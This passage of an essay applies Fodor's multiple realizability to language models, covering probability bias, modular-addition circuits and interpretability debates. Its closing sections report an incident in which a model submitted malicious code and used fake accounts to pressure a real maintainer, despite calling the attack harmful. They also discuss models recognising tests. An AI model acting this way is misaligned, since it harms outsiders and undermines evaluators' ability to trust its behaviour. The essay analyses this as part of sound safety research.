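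The errors also went in the predicted direction. When a message ended with the words "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own". It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy, but with only 32% accuracy in reverse alphabetical order, which Internet text mentions far less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which texts mention about equally often.

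These results are now dated, and the first follow-up tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 trained to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did not repeat the counting test, but they found that the model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, though it reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking for lists in which every word began with the same letter. The model also tended to produce more reasoning text when the right answer was improbable.

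Much stronger reasoning models have since replaced o1-preview, and its scores are weak evidence of how large the effect is in them. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, found a related tendency in small Gemma and Llama models. They gave the models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but each model had its own marked preferences. The experiment measured these preferences, not how often the models decode real messages correctly.

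The study of GPT-4 shows the value of starting at the computational level, since it predicted strange failures that few people would have thought to look for. But it did not establish the mechanism behind them. For o1-preview, McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias might enter as the model writes each word, or as it chooses between lines of reasoning. The training task is compatible with both. The training task also only partly explains the behavior of models that have had further training, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers have failed to predict many capabilities from the training objective.

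Several models with different weights were all sensitive to probability, which makes this sensitivity look like a law of a special science. This isn't yet evidence of multiple realization, because the models might all produce the effect in the same way. Finding out would require looking inside them, as researchers have done for a much simpler task.

### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap round after a fixed maximum, as on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. At Marr's first level, we can state the function completely by saying that it takes a and b and returns the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

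Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this for n = 113. They then worked out an algorithm from its weights. The network first places each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, and then adds two angles using the standard identities:

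cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is correct. On a single circle some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network uses five values of k and adds up the scores, which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues found that performance fell to chance when they removed these five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

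This became known as the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then described a second one. It uses the same circles, but instead of adding the angles it takes the point halfway between a and b. That midpoint is:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in the large brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum. The first factor gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and which side it is on. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify that line. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 10 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 1 are both on the line that passes halfway between 12 and 1. The pizza algorithm is named for the slices these lines cut the disc into. It needs only absolute values, which the simple units in these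 networks can compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

The pizza, unlike the clock, has trouble with two numbers that are directly opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, so it doesn't determine their sum. On a clock face, 3 and 9 make 12, and 4 and 10 make 2, but both pairs have the same midpoint. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

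The algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that controls how it combines information from different inputs. Networks with standard attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. In one network with uniform attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

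If this is right, modular addition is a very clear case of multiple realization. The networks learned the same function from the same kind of data, but they compute it in different ways. The case would probably also pass Polger and Shapiro's test, since the clock and the pizza differ in how they compute the answer. Two clock networks that differ only in their values of k are more like the steel and aluminium corkscrews.

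### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition is met by 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second by 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

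The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together on its own circle and include the right answer. Different frequencies pick out different sets, and adding their contributions singles out the answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers. They compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. The comparison comes from computer science, but it is close to Fodor's way of thinking.

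In a second paper from much the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the groups of neurons that share a frequency, including those in trained networks that the pizza's discoverers had published. The inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc in both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, which is what the midpoint method produces. A true clock would put every pair (a, b) with the same sum at a single point on the rim. They prove that a clock cannot arise if each first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and treats the two inputs symmetrically, and they report that trained networks almost always meet these conditions.

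This is strong evidence against two separate algorithms, at least at the first layer, where the difference was supposed to arise. The networks still differ, since Zhong and colleagues had found that the gap between a and b affected the strength of the correct output much more in their pizza network than in their clock network. The evidence also doesn't refute all of the original clock account, because the pizza route can produce the cosine of the summed angle too. The dispute is about how the network computes that cosine. Some researchers still treat the clock as settled, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered on that basis.

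Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found one real difference. Networks they trained to receive a and b side by side, instead of adding their representations first, formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps both angles separate. The disc is a projection of the torus, so the two shapes are related but not the same.

Whether networks look alike also depends on how we describe them. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn modular multiplication by a messier method than addition, because their weights seemed to involve every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to the wrong choice of mathematical description. If n is prime, every number from 1 to n − 1 is a power of one fixed number modulo n, so one can multiply by adding exponents. With n = 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5. Once the analysis uses the exponents,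 only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about grain applies here too, because two networks can seem to share nothing until someone describes them in the right terms.

### What convergence would do to Fodor's premise

The two papers on modular addition have opposite implications for Fodor. If the clock and the pizza are different circuits that carry out one abstract algorithm, then multiple realization still holds, but one level down. If the circuits are the same after all, this is not a case of multiple realization, and a bridge law could connect an algorithm to a type of internal structure. The law would hold only for networks of a certain design, so the reduction would be local, of the sort Kim proposed. Other systems, such as pocket calculators, can do modular addition without representing numbers as points on a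 circle.

Modular addition is a tiny task, so it would be rash to generalize from it to language models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader conjecture, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. The similarities between today's models are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. Most of these models learn from human writing and photographs, and many have similar architectures, so we would expect them to resemble one another even if very different representations would work just as well.

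If convergence turned out to be widespread, Fodor's logical point would be unaffected, but his prediction of irreducibility, as applied to language models, would lose support because there would be fewer dissimilar realizations. The shared structures would not be individual weights, however, since those differ from one trained network to the next. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc only by treating a whole group of neurons as a unit, and a reduction to such groups would itself be fairly high-level.

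Convergence would also support a general psychology of language models, because it would answer Kim's objection from jade. If most models worked the same way internally, a regularity found in one would be good evidence about the others.

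## Does autonomy justify studying language models without their weights?

If a general psychology of language models is possible, perhaps researchers can build it without opening the models up. Hardly anyone states the argument for this in full, but in Fodor's terms it would go roughly like this:

1. Language models share stable regularities that we can state in terms of behaviour or cognition, such as a bias towards probable text.
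2. The internal states that produce these regularities differ in kind from model to model.
3. A description in terms of weights would therefore miss what the models have in common.
4. So researchers can study the regularities without looking at the weights.

People who reason this way about language models seldom cite Fodor. Bakshi does cite the 1974 paper, but to argue that scaling up models cannot by itself produce general intelligence, which gives no reason to ignore weights. Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, such as connecting symbols to the things they stand for and taking part in institutions, and assigns them to the levels of different sciences. Bakshi concludes that scaling is not enough because none of the constraints reduces to another, so progress on one does not carry over to the rest. This doesn't follow from irreducibility alone. Money does not reduce to physics,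 but a printing press can still make banknotes, and one change to how a network is trained might likewise satisfy several constraints at once.

The evidence for varied internal states is mixed, as the dispute over modular addition showed. But even if claims 1 to 3 are all true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that evidence about the inside of a system has no bearing on a theory whose kinds are not internal kinds.

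### "Mere implementation" and the rules of chess

Fodor came close to making this assumption about neural networks. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on the connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the mind works by applying rules to structured symbols, and that a neural network could at best be a "mere implementation" of such a system. In that case, they thought, psychologists could learn nothing about cognition from the network.

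McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, cite Fodor's 1974 paper and accept the ontological autonomy of psychology. They reject the inference from this to a strong form of methodological autonomy, on which the study of the mind "can and must" proceed independently of the study of its implementation.

McGrath and Russin use chess as their example. People can play it with plastic pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so being a pawn is not a physical property. Someone who studies chess strategy can ignore what the pawns are made of because they already know the rules. But an observer who had to work out the rules by watching people play could get clues from the pieces. The ones in the front row are all the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move in the same way. A set made of coconuts might not offer this clue, but it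 is still useful in sets that do. McGrath and Russin think cognitive scientists are in the observer's position, since they don't already know the rules of the mind.

This seems to decisively refute the claim that researchers must study language models without their weights, but not the claim that they can. A patient observer of chess games could learn how pawns move from the moves alone. So researchers may still be able to do good work without the weights, and what they lose will depend on how informative the inside of a particular model turns out to be.

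McGrath and Russin also say that "not all implementation is 'mere'", because they think Fodor and Pylyshyn use "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, a theory specifies every step in advance and the implementation carries out exactly those steps, so it cannot surprise anyone. Psychologists' own concepts are much vaguer. Many psychologists believe, for example, that people understand sentences by combining the meanings of the parts, but they have not settled exactly how. A network could implement this ability in a way that nobody expected, which might lead psychologists to revise their theory.

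They do grant that the 1988 charge works against connectionists who wanted to get rid of symbols and rules. If a language model writes grammatical sentences because it builds something like a syntax tree inside, its success supports syntactic theory instead of replacing it. But researchers find out whether it builds one by examining its internal states.

### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan defend studying models through their inputs and outputs, though they do not appeal to Fodor. They separate prompt engineering, in which people tinker until a prompt works, from prompt science, in which researchers vary prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim. One such claim is that adding "let's think step by step" to a maths problem makes a model more accurate. Through prompting, researchers discovered both this effect and models' ability to pick up a new task from a few examples.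 Holtzman and Tan say that interpretability research, by contrast, has mostly confirmed hypotheses people already held.

Critics of prompting often complain that trivial changes in wording can change a model's answer. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is worth studying, because a comma that looks meaningless to us may have predicted something in the training data. That is fair, but claim 1 requires stable regularities, and a regularity that disappears when someone moves a comma is not stable. Their better answer is that the most important effects, including that of step-by-step reasoning, have held up across families of large models.

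The history Holtzman and Tan tell is good evidence that prompting leads to discoveries, but weaker evidence about what explains them. Prompting a model to work step by step raises its accuracy, but the improvement doesn't show whether the model relies on the steps it writes down or reaches its answer in some other way. Holtzman and Tan would accept most of this. They want researchers to use prompting to find anomalies and mechanistic work to explain them. In the precedent they cite, researchers noticed that transformers copy earlier passages of text, and later identified "induction heads", the components that do the copying.

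### Weather, molecules and complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more hostile to mechanistic work in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare language models to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. Fodor could have used the same examples, though Hendrycks and Hiscott don't mention him.

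They also argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up about a paragraph. Compressing the weights into such an explanation will lose the edge cases, which are often where the danger lies.

This argument would count equally against a psychological description of a model, which is about a paragraph long and leaves out edge cases too. It also assumes that one explanation has to cover the whole model, but a researcher who wants to know how a model does one thing, such as adding numbers, can leave out nearly everything else.

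Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns to change what the model does. This requires reading and altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. So although Hendrycks and Hiscott call their approach "top-down", they are arguing for larger units of analysis inside the network, not for studying models from the outside.

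Many mechanistic researchers want larger units too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that mechanisms are nested inside one another. A neuron's firing can help explain how an animal sees, and can itself be explained by ion channels. Neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other, so Williams and colleagues reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism. On their view, representation engineering could also count as a search for mechanisms.

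Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, even use neural networks to illustrate the pitfalls of reductionism, since knowing every weight in a network is not enough to understand it. Researchers want to find "features", the variables a network computes with, which are generally not single neurons or weights. Defenders of mechanistic interpretability therefore also accept Claim 3. They agree that a list of weights explains very little, and conclude that they should look for better descriptions of what the weights do.

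Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that the field should be judged by its results, which they called "roughly nonexistent", and they could point to several failures. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when some of the network's layers were set to random values. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but these neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting activations into interpretable features, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

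That verdict looks too harsh by the end of 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to audit its model Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined each test transcript with these tools, and a judge scored how far the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. A developer wants this information and cannot reliably get it from the model's words.

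The result is modest, though. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's test awareness changed its behaviour, or in which direction. The result also doesn't clearly count against Hendrycks and Hiscott, since reading a state like test awareness from a model's internals is close to what they recommend.

### Behaviour across contexts

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) criticizes the practice of looking inside a model for beliefs, desires and intentions. Friedman and Duede call their position anti-reductionist, but they cite Fodor's 1987 book on mental representation, not his 1974 paper.

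Researchers who look for beliefs in a model often train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations. They might feed the model "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and train the probe to tell from the activations which sentence is true. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, they infer that the model represents truth. Some early probes failed on sentences containing a negation. Later ones did better, but Friedman and Duede have a deeper worry.

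A probe might not be able to distinguish belief from acceptance. For the length of a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent, and act on it, without believing it. Belief follows the evidence and stays much the same across settings, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and the stakes and see what happens.

Friedman and Duede take as their model a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who thought their own field had become too absorbed in neural circuits. One of its examples is weakly electric fish, which sense objects with an electric field and adjust the field when another fish's signal interferes. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the fish's whole body. When they watched fish hunting, they realized that signals this broad mostly come from other fish, while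 prey produce signals that cover only a small part of the body. They then tried these narrower signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

The story is a good argument for neuroscientists watching animals, but it ends with the discovery of a mechanism, which they located by studying behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues wanted to combine the study of components with the study of the whole animal in its environment. Williams and colleagues say much the same about neural networks, and think that patterns of breakdown and odd behaviour in edge cases can point to a particular algorithm. Friedman and Duede don't ask anyone to give up mechanistic work either, but they deny that it is the largest part of the explanation. A researcher could also answer their worry about acceptance by running a probe while varying the evidence and the stakes, although they doubt that suitable data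 would be easy to design.

They propose that behavioural researchers use severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of a hypothesis H is severe if a system would almost certainly fail it when H is false (P(pass | not H) is close to zero). They concede that even a severe test in one context may not predict what a model will do in another, and they regard this caution as an advantage. It is also a serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to release a model into untested conditions.

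### Exceptions and safety

Fodor expected the laws of special sciences to have exceptions, and expected lower-level sciences to explain them. His argument therefore seems least helpful to people who study rare failures, although none of the work discussed above draws this conclusion. A psychologist can be very pleased with a generalization that holds 999 times in 1,000, but a safety researcher may care mainly about the one exception. If some peculiarity of how a particular model realizes the generalization causes that exception, the generalization cannot be used to predict it.

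The level that explains an exception need not be the lowest one. Physiology, not particle physics, explains why the shopkeeper faints at the till. Also, some apparent exceptions only show that the psychology was too crude. If a model attacks a stranger's computer, contrary to its usual behaviour, because it thinks the stranger is part of an exercise, the explanation is still psychological.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had to consider this explanation in 2026, after it gave models a hacking exercise with access to the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives a total of 122 runs, and in 10 of them a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Most of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took such action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*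 (2026). The behavior was far from rare in this exercise, but if a model did something like this once in every 1,000 runs, there would be an 89% chance of not seeing it in 122 runs.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The model had called its targets "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were simulated.

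Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in the full technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by replaying the incident with simulated tools. Models on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

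With about four additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, yet it still attacked in every sample with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they described attacking as harmful to real people.

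So a sincere mistake about the maintainer is not enough to explain the attacks. Friedman and Duede cite experiments in which models' stated opinions and their choices shifted together, but here the model's choices did not match its stated opinions. This looks more like acceptance than belief, as if the model treated the maintainer as an acceptable target for the purposes of the task, whatever the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. All the clearly bad reasons they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they relied on the model's answers and written reasoning and had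 little information about its training.

A larger experiment, which put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, showed that the incident was not a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's later models almost never did, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

This could mean that Anthropic had made its models safer. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment and how much to models recognizing the test. In Mayo's terms, the test is not severe for the later models, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects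 a test would pass.

Suspicion also makes the results of models that fail harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of samples that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5, after all, had said that its targets were simulated when they were real.

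Language models now show observer effects, although in 2025 Holtzman and Tan could still write that they "do not suffer from observer effects" and are in that respect easier to study than people. Researchers can respond by making their simulations more realistic, as AISI is trying to do, but more capable models may also get better at spotting them. Researchers could also suppress the pattern inside the model that corresponds to suspecting a test, then run the scenarios again. If the attacks came back, the earlier good behaviour had depended on the suspicion. If they did not, the model might really be safer, or the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern.
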